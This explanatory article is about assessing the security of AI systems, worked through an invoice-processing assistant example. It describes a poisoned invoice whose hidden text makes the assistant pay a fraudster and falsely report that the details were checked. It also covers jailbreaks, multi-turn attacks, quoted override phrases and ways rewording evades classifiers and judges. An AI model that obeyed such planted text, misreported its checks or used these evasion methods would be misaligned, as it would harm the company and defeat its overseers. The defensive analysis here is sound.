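# Security in the assessment of AI trustworthiness: screening malicious inputs and checking models against an organisation's requirements before release

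## What does it mean to assess an AI system's trustworthiness, and where does security fit?

The trustworthiness of an AI system is the degree to which people are justified in relying on it for its intended use (Pu, Gao and colleagues, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). The international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026), also requires proof, defining trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". Assessing trustworthiness means gathering that proof and judging whether it is enough. Security, meaning protection against deliberate harm, is one part of that assessment.

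The intended use matters because a system can deserve reliance for one job but not for another. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce its own, may be good enough to draft a polite reminder to a customer but far from good enough to handle money. A mid-sized company might use an office assistant built on such a model to process the invoices that suppliers send by email. The assistant reads each invoice, picks out the amount, due date and bank account, compares them with the company's records and prepares a payment. An accounts employee then releases or stops the payment. The assistant is trustworthy if the company has good grounds to let it do this work, with these invoices and this employee checking.

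Whether the employee trusts the assistant is a separate question from whether the assistant is trustworthy. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) treats trust as a person's decision to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as the properties that justify the decision. After two hundred correct invoices, the employee will probably stop reading them closely. A survey at that point would record high trust, but it would measure the employee's attitude, not the assistant's properties. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users can misjudge how trustworthy a system is. Many philosophers also hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase quoted in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), but a company checking an invoice assistant can ignore that factor.

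People who build and buy these systems tend to define trustworthiness in equally practical terms. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), someone working in insurance wanted no data leakage and results that are repeatable or grounded. A retail banker wanted a process that performs as planned and that auditors can trace. A third interviewee said "I don't trust AI at all" and put his confidence in the human checks, risk assessments and quality gates around the model. Researchers are more divided. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, found a tension between work that bases trustworthiness on being able to see how a system reaches its outputs and work that bases it on demonstrated reliability, however opaque the system. Security testing mostly fits the second view, since testers attack the system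 and count how many attacks succeed.

### The lists of dimensions

Relying on an AI system can go wrong in many ways, so frameworks break trustworthiness into dimensions. Two lists of these dimensions come up often. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out seven requirements written by an expert group, which followed them with a self-assessment checklist in 2020. The two lists divide trustworthiness differently.

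| Concern | NIST | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Could it endanger people or property? | Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Does it withstand attack? | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Does it respect personal information? | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Can people understand it, and does someone answer for it? | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency; accountability |
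| Does it treat people fairly? | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Do people stay in control? | No entry of its own | Human agency and oversight |
| What does it do to society and the environment? | No entry of its own | Societal and environmental well-being |

Security is a separate item in the American list, while the European list includes it under a broader heading. That heading has four parts, and resilience to attack is listed first, according to PANELFIT, a European project on data-protection guidelines. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) uses six requirements and combines privacy with security. TrustLLM, a benchmark for language models, has eight dimensions, according to Pu and colleagues. They include robustness and privacy, but none is called security. A "trustworthiness score" may therefore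 be based on a thorough security assessment or on none, depending on which list is used.

NIST is rewriting its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a note now on the framework's opening page, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of those topics concerns security. NIST's newest documents also use "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones use AI, a change NIST attributes to an executive order of September 29, 2026.

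### Security, safety and privacy

Safety concerns the harm a system does when it fails during its intended use. NIST's definition covers danger to life, health, property and the environment. Kowald and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Uber crash, in which a self-driving car's software failed to detect a pedestrian, even though nobody had attacked it, and the car killed the person.

Security concerns deliberate harm. A secure system maintains confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (only authorised people can change the data) and availability (the system works when its users need it), even under attack. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno tampered with the tasks a coding agent was using to improve its own working instructions. The agent then added a standing instruction to skip a check on whether a website's identity is genuine.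 Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks that had not been tampered with.

A privacy failure is the improper collection, use or disclosure of information about people, and it can happen without an attacker. Suppose an employee asks the invoice assistant why a clinic's bills were so high last month, and the answer names a colleague and quotes a diagnosis from an attached report. The employee was allowed to use the assistant, but the disclosure was still improper. Privacy and security often fail together, as in the Equifax breach, which exposed the private records of millions of people.

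The distinction matters to an assessor because the same loss can call for different tests. Suppose the assistant prepares a payment to the wrong account. If the model misread a digit in a bad scan, the company can estimate how often that happens by running a large sample of ordinary invoices and counting the errors. That test doesn't help if someone wrote the invoice to make the model pick the wrong account. VTT, the Finnish research centre, explained in a 2019 report that random events may be unlikely to expose a weakness, but that this probability means nothing once someone searches for the weakness on purpose. If one invoice layout in 100,000 confuses the model, a company might reasonably accept the risk from honest suppliers, but a fraudster who discovers that layout will use it every time.

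Misuse is harder to classify. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) groups it with malfunction and unintended actions, apart from attacks that target the AI system itself. Yet an employee who talks the assistant into helping with a fraud is acting deliberately and using the assistant as a tool. It makes sense to test for this alongside attacks from outside, since both the employee and the outsider write inputs meant to get the model to break its operator's rules.

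### What there is to protect, and who can reach it

A model is one component of an AI system. In *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems*, Ekeh (2026) also counts the software and hardware that run the model, the system that trained it and the interface that receives input. For the invoice assistant, the system would also include the mailbox, the supplier register, the payment software and the company's standing instructions. Testing the model alone cannot show whether an email can change a supplier's bank details, because that depends partly on what the register allows the assistant to do.

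*Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (2024) explains that attackers can target a model at two stages, training and inference. Training uses example data to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Inference uses the trained model to produce an output from an input. A NIST draft (2026) classifies the known kinds of attack by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goal. The company in the example probably bought its model ready-made, so it can monitor inference itself but knows only what the vendor discloses about training. That changes if it trains the model further on its own old invoices, which then become training data to protect.

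An asset is anything of value that needs protection. Ekeh separates business assets, such as training data and users' input, from the system assets that support them. The invoice assistant's business assets include the company's money, its ability to pay bills on time, the bank details and prices that suppliers disclose in their invoices, personal data about staff and self-employed suppliers, and whatever employees type into the assistant. The system assets are the model and its weights, the standing instructions, the mailbox, the register, the logs, and the assistant's credentials for the payment software.

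Several groups of people can send text to the model. Administrators write its standing instructions and employees ask it questions, and the company intends the assistant to do what they tell it, within limits. Suppliers send invoices and attachments, which the assistant should read for amounts and dates without following any instructions in them. Anyone else who knows or guesses the email address can send the same kinds of documents while posing as a supplier. If suppliers can edit their own entries in the register, the text they enter there also reaches the model when the assistant looks them up, perhaps weeks later.

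### From asset to evidence

Once an assessor knows the assets and who can reach them, they can work from threats to security requirements, then to controls and evidence. A threat is a way someone could harm an asset. A security requirement states what the system must withstand or protect, in terms that somebody can check. A control is a measure that fulfils the requirement, and evidence is whatever shows that it does.

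For example, the company keeps a supplier's bank account number in a register. The threat is an invoice whose text gets the assistant to replace that number with another. The requirement might be that no content of an incoming email may change an account number on file. As controls, the company could deny the assistant permission to edit the register and have an employee phone the supplier before any change. For evidence, a tester inspects the permissions, sends in a few hundred doctored invoices and then checks the register for changes.

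Even in this small case, the company needs a second requirement for the payment itself, because the assistant could leave the register untouched and still write a different account number into the payment it prepares. The requirements and tests depend on how carefully the company lists its assets at the start, since an asset that nobody listed will get no requirement and no test.

The evidence also varies in strength. A tester can read a permission setting and confirm that the assistant has no way to edit the register. If the company relied instead on an input screen, a component that checks inputs before the model acts on them, the tester could only try examples, and a screen that stopped three hundred doctored invoices might let the next one through. A document stating that a control exists is the weakest evidence, since a control can be in place and not work.

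This approach follows an older idea in quality management. NIST uses the ISO 9000 definition of validation, which is confirming by objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for a specific intended use. NIST's recent draft on testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), has each organisation build an assessment around its own objectives, on the ground that AI systems and their uses differ too much for one fixed method. Ekeh, at the University of Tartu, goes on to score coverage, the share of a defined list of requirements that a system fulfils.

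### Does security come first?

Ekeh suggests that an organisation with seven or eight dimensions to check should start with security. Frameworks that cover every dimension are too complex for companies to cope with, Ekeh writes, and a narrower assessment avoids paralysis. Ekeh also claims that security is the foundation for the other dimensions. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) allows, in general terms, that one requirement can depend on another to work in a trustworthy way.

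Ekeh asserts the dependence more than argues for it, but evidence about the other dimensions is valid only while the system remains secure. Suppose testers have shown that the invoice assistant reads amounts correctly, treats small and large suppliers alike and logs everything it does. Those results apply to the assistant as it was when they tested it. If an outsider can alter the model, its instructions or the records it consults, the assistant in use next week may be different, and the accuracy and fairness results may no longer apply. An intruder who can edit the logs also removes accountability.

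A secure system can still work badly or unfairly. An assistant that no outsider can tamper with may misread every invoice written in Polish, or put small suppliers at the back of the queue each month, and strong security will fix neither fault. NIST describes "highly secure but unfair systems" as undesirable, and it places "valid and reliable" at the base of its diagram of trustworthiness characteristics. The European guidelines, as reproduced by The IT Law Wiki, say that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and describe each of these as "necessary but not sufficient".

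According to *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks*, the dependence runs both ways, because bias and a lack of transparency can also weaken cybersecurity. That seems right, since if nobody can follow how the assistant picks an account number, nobody will quickly notice when someone has interfered with the choice. Ekeh's own trial scored eight systems built on language models against lists of requirements, mostly from their public documentation, and such scores cannot show whether fairness or accuracy depends on security.

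The security-first argument supports only treating security as something like a veto. A serious security flaw is reason enough not to rely on the invoice assistant, however accurate it is, but a clean security result is no reason to rely on it if it cannot read invoices. How early to check for such a flaw depends on how exposed the system is to attack. Few people could attack a model that sorts a museum's scanned photographs on a computer with no network connection, and fewer would want to, so it makes sense to assess accuracy first. The invoice assistant needs an early security check because it prepares payments based on messages sent to a mailbox that anyone can write to.

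## What can a malicious input do to a model in use?

A malicious input is text, an image or other data that someone creates to make a model break its operator's rules, leak information, fail or waste resources. The attacker needs only a way to get data to the model, not its weights or access to the company's network. For an attack on the invoice assistant, an email address is enough. *Input threats*, a page from OWASP, a community project on software security, calls such attacks "threats through use".

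Sorting malicious inputs by what they damage helps a tester know where to look afterwards. A wrong account number (integrity) shows up in the payment queue. A leaked price list (confidentiality) may show up only in an outgoing message, and wasted computing (availability) may show up only on the monthly bill.

### Wrong readings and planted instructions

An attack on integrity can be as small as a change to a few pixels. The attacker looks for a change δ to an input x that is too small for a person to notice but makes the model give a wrong output for x + δ, or the particular output the attacker wants. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes affect the output most. Without the weights, the attacker can send variants and observe the outputs, or practise on a similar model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,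 2025), cites altered images that led models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. On a scanned invoice, a few specks might make the model read a 1 as a 7 while an employee still sees a 1.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and types the text into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in a document, web page or tool output that the model will read later. The user is often the victim of indirect injection, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. The harm grows when the model is an agent, meaning that it calls tools and acts on what they return, because it can then send an email or prepare a payment instead of only writing a bad answer.

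A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce content its policy forbids. Many papers also use the term loosely for direct injection, but one can occur without the other. An employee who talks the assistant into writing a fraudulent letter has jailbroken it. Planted text that makes the assistant swap one account number for another needs no forbidden content, because preparing payments is the assistant's job.

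Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why jailbreaks work. A model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and the refusal training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands, so a request in an uncommon language may get through. In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, Karagjaur (2025) tried 100 jailbreak prompts from a public collection on Mistral Small 3.1. Of the applicable prompts, 78% produced harmful output, and 70% still did with the official safety measure switched on. These are rough estimates because the test covered only one model and 100 prompts, but both figures are high.

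### Why a model can obey an invoice

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an invoice arrives, the company's software builds a prompt from the standing instructions, the email, the text of the attachment and the supplier's entry in the register. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and writes its answer by predicting one token at a time. The software can add labels that mark where the invoice begins and ends, but those labels are tokens too. Nothing inside the model stops words in the invoice from steering the answer as the standing instructions do.

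In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) map the boundaries between parties who don't trust each other in a commercial model service. They find that only the boundary between developer instructions, user input and outside content has "no enforcement point in current models".

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals against expecting the same fix for prompt injection, and argues that it may never be fully preventable because a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions to enforce.

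Developers train models to give priority to their operator's instructions, and they mark outside content as data. Both measures make injection harder, but attackers can keep rewording an instruction until one version works.

David C therefore puts more weight on limiting what a fooled model can do, and cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while processing that party's text. Under this rule, the invoice assistant could not edit the register while reading a supplier's invoice.

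### One poisoned invoice

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in the name of one of the company's suppliers, with a plausible amount and layout. The file also contains hidden instructions for the assistant to pay into a different account and report that the details match.

The company's software extracts all the text from the file, visible or not, and places it in the prompt. If the injection works, the assistant prepares a payment with the right supplier, the right amount and the fraudster's account number, and adds a note saying it has checked the register. The payment is correctly formatted, so the payment software does not flag it. The employee, who has already seen two hundred correct invoices, reads only the name and the amount before releasing the payment.

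With different planted text, the same invoice could get the assistant to copy a competitor's prices into a reply, or to spend an hour on a pointless task before it reads the next email. The company could block the theft by having the payment software take account numbers from the register and ignore any the model writes. That control works even when the injection succeeds, provided that the assistant can't edit the register.

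In February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this kind of hijacking on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using a web page with planted instructions. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes OpenClaw as able to act without continuous human oversight. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes entries from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, lists the result as "Command & Control", the security term for an attacker remotely directing a compromised system. The entry classes the case as an exercise, so it shows that the attack is possible but is not evidence of actual losses.

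Criminals have also tried indirect injection. Check Point Research found a malware sample in circulation, called Skynet, that contained text apparently meant to mislead language models that inspect suspicious files. According to PromptRiskDB, the injection didn't work on the models the researchers tested, and the malware looked unfinished.

### Leaks and exhausted budgets

An attacker can copy a model by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training a second model on the pairs. The attacker can use the copy to compete with the original or to practise further attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and others recovered one layer of weights from commercial language models using only queries.

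Other attackers want the training data. Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in that data. It works because models tend to respond differently to records they trained on. If the company trained its assistant on old invoices, a rival might learn that it buys from a certain supplier. Testers can measure such leaks before release. The text in the prompt is often easier to extract. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden instructions for some pairs of models and datasets.

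All of these attacks require the attacker to see the model's outputs. An employee can see them, but a stranger who emails an invoice sees them only if the assistant replies. Indirect injection can open a channel where none existed, for example by getting an agent to forward emails or request a web address that contains the stolen data. A company assessing its assistant should therefore list every way the assistant can send something out and every way text can reach it.

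Attacks on availability can use up computing power or money. An attacker can send a flood of requests, or a few that take unusually long to process. Planted text can also tell a model that it may not use one of its tools, which might stop the invoice assistant from making register checks. If the company pays its vendor by use, an attacker can run up the bill while the service keeps working normally. Karagjaur lists this as "denial of wallet", and an alarm that goes off only when the system is down would not detect it.

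Researchers have paid much less attention to these losses. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues classified, 44.2% focus on whether the model behaves as its policy requires, while a combined 13.3% focus on availability and cost, accountability, or whether customers get the model they pay for. The real imbalance is probably larger, because the team included only representative studies of model behaviour but searched for all the studies it could find on the neglected topics.

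### Attacks that no single input reveals

An input screen has at least a chance of catching the poisoned invoice, because the whole attack is in one file. Someone copying a model can send ordinary invoices and get ordinary answers, so the attack is detectable only from the number and spread of the queries.

An attacker can hide an attack in a conversation in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method called Crescendo, in which a user jailbreaks a model through a series of prompts that each seem harmless. A second language model can write the series automatically. An attacker can also split an indirect injection across documents, so that the first only sends the model to another, which contains the remaining instructions. Cost attacks can use either many simple queries or a few demanding ones, according to insidejob's *Cost Harvesting*, a copy of an ATLAS entry.

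The company has to keep a history of inputs and limit what each account can do to catch an attack spread over many inputs. If it allows each account 500 requests a day, an attacker who needs 50,000 would take 100 days with one account but could finish in a day with a hundred. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around query limits and detection of suspicious queries. A tester who sends the assistant one doctored file at a time will learn nothing about its resistance to such attacks. The tester needs to replay whole sequences, preferably from several accounts.

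### How the published lists compare

Karagjaur reviewed 45 sources and identified in them 13 classes of attack with 24 variants. The thesis links each threat to the business asset that the attacker compromises first, the system asset that gives access to it, and the security criterion at stake. One of its tables covers 13 threats to input data, a separate count from the 13 classes of attack.

| Threat to input data | What the attacker does | System asset | Criterion |
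|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Feeds the model deceptive input | Input interface | Integrity |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it | Input interface | Integrity, availability |
| Jailbreak | Gets around the model's restrictions | Input interface | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training examples from outputs | Input interface | Confidentiality |
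| Model extraction | Copies the model through queries | Input interface | Confidentiality |
| Property inference | Learns general facts about the training data | Input interface | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Overloads the system | Input interface | Availability |
| Denial of wallet | Runs up the cost of use | Input interface | Availability |
| Poisoning | Corrupts data used for training | Input interface | Integrity, availability |
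| Side-channel attack | Measures the hardware, such as its power use | Hardware | Confidentiality |
| Cyber-physical attack | Exploits flaws in underlying software or hardware | Hardware | Availability |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts and changes data on its way to the model | Model | Integrity |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Input interface, model | Confidentiality |

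Ten of the thirteen threats come through the input interface. Poisoning is among them because some systems retrain on what users send, so a doctored invoice could later become training data. An input screen can't stop someone from measuring the hardware's power use. The criterion column lists model extraction as a threat to the confidentiality of input data because the attacker starts there, although the company loses the model.

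The table has no row for indirect prompt injection. The nearest entry, jailbreak, concerns getting around restrictions on what a model may produce. Karagjaur searched the literature between February and April 2024, and the thesis turns each threat found into a security requirement, such as resisting jailbreaks. A company could therefore meet all thirteen requirements without testing whether its model follows malicious instructions planted in an invoice.

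NIST's taxonomy puts indirect injection in its own class. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal: availability, integrity or privacy (which Karagjaur calls confidentiality), plus misuse for models that generate content. They also consider what the attacker controls. Someone who can query the model can attempt a jailbreak, while someone who can change a document the model will read can attempt an indirect injection. The company can use this distinction to work out whether employees, suppliers or strangers could carry out each attack.

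ATLAS follows the course of an attack. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists 16 tactics as of May 2026. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as gathering information about the victim or causing the final harm. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes injection as a possible foothold for later steps. An assessor who reads the poisoned invoice this way would also ask how the fraudster learned the supplier's name and what happens after the assistant prepares the payment. ATLAS also changes faster than a thesis or a NIST report can. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports monthly releases, more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and wider coverage of agents.

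Users of ATLAS can now filter techniques by maturity, which could help a company with little time decide what to test first. The copied entries list direct prompt injection as "realized" and cost harvesting as only "feasible", meaning that nobody has publicly demonstrated it. A spending limit on the assistant's account is still worth setting, because the grade doesn't measure how hard the attack is, and sending many simple queries takes little skill.

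## How does an input screen decide that an input is malicious?

An input screen returns a verdict on each text it checks, usually with a score. LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of screens from Meta, returns a decision to allow or block the text, a reason and a score. In the example from Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, a question about tomorrow's weather scores 0.0 and passes, while a message telling the model to ignore its instructions scores 0.95 and is blocked. Screens calculate these scores in different ways, and each method misses different attacks.

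### Where a screen sits and what follows a flag

The invoice assistant could have one screen for what employees type, another for the invoices that arrive by email, and a third for whatever the assistant's tools return, such as a supplier's entry in the register. The third is easy to forget because the register belongs to the company, but suppliers may write parts of it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a company can audit a connector to an outside service and still receive poisoned text through it.

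According to Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, agent software usually either drops a flagged text or stops the task and asks a human. If the software drops a harmless invoice, the supplier goes unpaid and may not learn why. Asking an employee is safer, but people tire of being asked. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gentler response, in which the software passes the suspicious text to the model with a warning to treat it as suspect and go back to what the user asked for. A false alarm then does very little harm, but a real attack still reaches the model.

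The company could also log the flag and let the invoice through. This is a sensible way to test a new screen on real traffic, but a poor defence. Anthropic points out that once planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised action.

### Rules and statistical tests

The simplest screens search for known phrases. Someone writes a list of patterns, such as "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions", and the software flags any text that contains one. The search takes almost no computing power, and anyone can look up which rule a flagged text triggered. But it misses any wording that isn't on the list. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran 26 pattern detectors on a public collection made up largely of paraphrased attacks, and together they caught one of 60.

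Munirathinam then borrowed a method from biology, where researchers line up two protein sequences and score how well they match despite mutations. The software lines up the incoming text with each of 187 known attack phrases. An exact word match adds 3 points, a synonym adds 2, and each mismatched or extra word subtracts 1. For the known phrase "ignore all previous instructions", an exact copy would score 12, and "disregard every prior directive" would score 8 if all four words count as synonyms. With this addition, the pack caught 14 of the 60 attacks, but it also flagged more harmless prompts in another collection.

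Statistical tests look for text that doesn't fit its surroundings, so they don't need a list of phrases to search for. They rely on the fact that a planted instruction usually has a different author from the rest of the document. Munirathinam's test cuts a document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens and measures nine features of style in each, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters. It flags the document if the features shift by more than a set limit between any two neighbouring windows. It skips documents under 100 tokens because the measurements are too unstable.

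The style test made no errors on documents that Munirathinam had generated, in which the attacks were crude and many were loud commands. On 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased attacks, it caught none of the attacks. It would probably also flag some harmless invoices, because addresses, price tables and legal terms differ in style even when one honest supplier wrote them all.

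Munirathinam also proposes a test based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A small model would score each token, and the screen would flag an input with a sudden run of hard-to-predict tokens. Nobody has built this version yet. It would need a way to ignore account numbers and product codes, which are also hard to predict.

### Trained classifiers

Developers build a classifier by training a small language model on texts labelled as harmless or malicious, until it gives high scores to the malicious ones and low scores to the harmless ones. The classifier then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

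Prompt Guard 2, the classifier inside LlamaFirewall, comes in two sizes. The larger takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre chip, and the smaller about 19, according to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. Meta trained both on public collections of harmless text and known attacks, on attacks it generated itself, and on data from attempts to break the earlier version.

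Neither model size can process more than 512 tokens at once, so Meta advises users to split longer documents into segments and scan them in parallel. Each additional segment raises the chance of a false alarm. If a harmless segment has a 1% chance of being flagged, a harmless invoice with four segments has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of being flagged, assuming the errors are independent.

The definition of "malicious" matters at least as much as the size. Prompt Guard 2 applies the label only to text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attack is harmful or likely to work. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. A planted line that presents a new account number as a routine update contains no explicit override, so it may well pass the screen.

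OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. Any screen that looks for suspicious wording can miss these attacks, because a well-written one reads like ordinary business mail.

### Moving the threshold

A toy classifier with three yes-or-no features shows what a threshold does. It adds up points and converts the total z into a score:

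z = −4 + 3a + 2b + 2c

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *a* is 1 if the text cancels something earlier, *b* is 1 if it asks the reader to change an account number, and *c* is 1 if some of the text is invisible on the page. Each is 0 otherwise. A real classifier learns millions of weights, few of which have a meaning anyone could name.

The first invoice is from a supplier who is correcting a harmless mistake and writes "please disregard our previous invoice". Only a is 1, so z is −1 and the score is 0.27. The second is the poisoned invoice, with invisible text that tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and pay into a different account. All three features are 1, so z is 3 and the score is 0.95.

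If the fraudster makes the text in the poisoned invoice visible and rewords it as a polite notice of new bank details, only b is 1, so z is −2 and the score drops to 0.12.

| Threshold | Harmless correction (0.27) | Poisoned invoice (0.95) | Reworded poisoned invoice (0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.20 | Flagged | Flagged | Passes |
| 0.50 | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
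| 0.97 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Any threshold between 0.27 and 0.95 sorts the first two invoices correctly. No threshold can both catch the reworded attack and let the correction through, because the attack has the lower score. The company would need a different classifier, or a control that doesn't depend on wording.

If scores were true probabilities, the company could calculate its threshold from costs. Flagging an input would be worthwhile when its score was above F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed attack. With €5 for an employee's check and €20,000 for a stolen payment, the threshold would be about 0.00025.

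Scores are rarely that reliable, though. In one of Liu's tests, a classifier called PIGuard scored the tool message "Password updated." at 1.00. Developers therefore usually start by deciding what share of false alarms they can accept. The company could score 1,000 genuine past invoices and place the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, which would flag 1% of them.

An organisation would have to retune the threshold whenever the classifier changes. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same classifier five times from different random starting points and tuned a threshold for each, and the thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. They also tried every threshold on their own classifiers and found none that met their targets for both detection and false alarms.

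### Judges that know the task

The classifiers described so far check a text without access to the user's request. An instruction to forward a file is suspicious in an invoice but normal in an employee's message. A language-model judge can take this into account because the software gives it the user's request along with the text.

Liu gave two general-purpose models a user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability that the model's answer would begin with "Yes" rather than "No". This method needs no training, but it requires running a model with seven or eight billion parameters on every tool output, while both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 have well under one billion.

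A judge checks only for what its question covers. Liu's question was about unrequested actions, and one of the judges missed nearly all the attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own request. A broader question might have caught them, but with more false alarms. The judge also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate it as well as the assistant.

Anthropic avoids that last problem in Claude Code by adding a judge that receives only the user's messages and the action the agent is about to take, not tool outputs. The agent's own explanations are also left out, so a hijacked agent can't use them to influence the judge's decision. This is enough for some attacks, since sending passwords to an unknown website looks wrong whatever prompted it. A doctored payment is harder to catch. The judge would receive an instruction to process today's invoices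 and a payment with an account number, but no information about whether that number came from the register or from the fraudster. Anthropic accepts this limitation.

Meta made the opposite choice with AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, it reads the agent's reasoning and checks that its decisions still match what the user wants. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) described AlignmentCheck as experimental, though Meta already used the LlamaFirewall framework in production.

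### Probes inside the model

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads. A probe is a small formula that developers train to turn those numbers into a verdict. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability p:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x stands for the activations at one token, w for the weights and b for a constant. The function σ is the same one that turned z into a score for the invoices.

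A probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small language model would need about 8 billion. But only someone with access to the model's internals can build a probe, so a company that uses a model through its vendor's interface has to rely on the vendor for one.

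Training a probe to score a conversation as it unfolds takes care because each label applies to the whole conversation. Two conversations may open with the same harmless words, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

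Long inputs cause another problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks did badly on long prompts when trained on short ones. Some designs average the scores of all tokens, so a short attack barely changes the result. Suppose an attachment has 2,000 tokens. The 20 that belong to an attack score +5 each, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so the probe lets the attachment through.

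Taking the highest single score would give +5, but a probe that relies on one token can raise a false alarm over a fluke. One design by Kramár and colleagues averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training on long inputs would also help, but the team found it raised training costs more than tenfold.

### A cheap screen before an expensive one

Most inputs are harmless, so it's wasteful to run the best screen on all of them. A staged system first runs a screen that uses little compute and sends only suspicious inputs to a better one. The first screen can raise many false alarms because a flag only sends the input to the second screen.

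Anthropic's constitutional classifiers guard against jailbreaks, mainly requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers generate training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first version with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. This version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

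Attackers found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own, for example by having the model use code words. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computing power than the first pair of classifiers, so they looked for ways to reduce that.

The team first screened traffic with a smaller classifier that used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges to it. Average compute per exchange was therefore 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 times what the large classifier uses on one exchange, and most of that went on the first stage. The team then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute. In the production version, about 5.5% of traffic was escalated to the large classifier, so the average fell to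 about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving.

After escalation, the production version combines the raw scores of the two stages, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This works better than combining two similar classifiers because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

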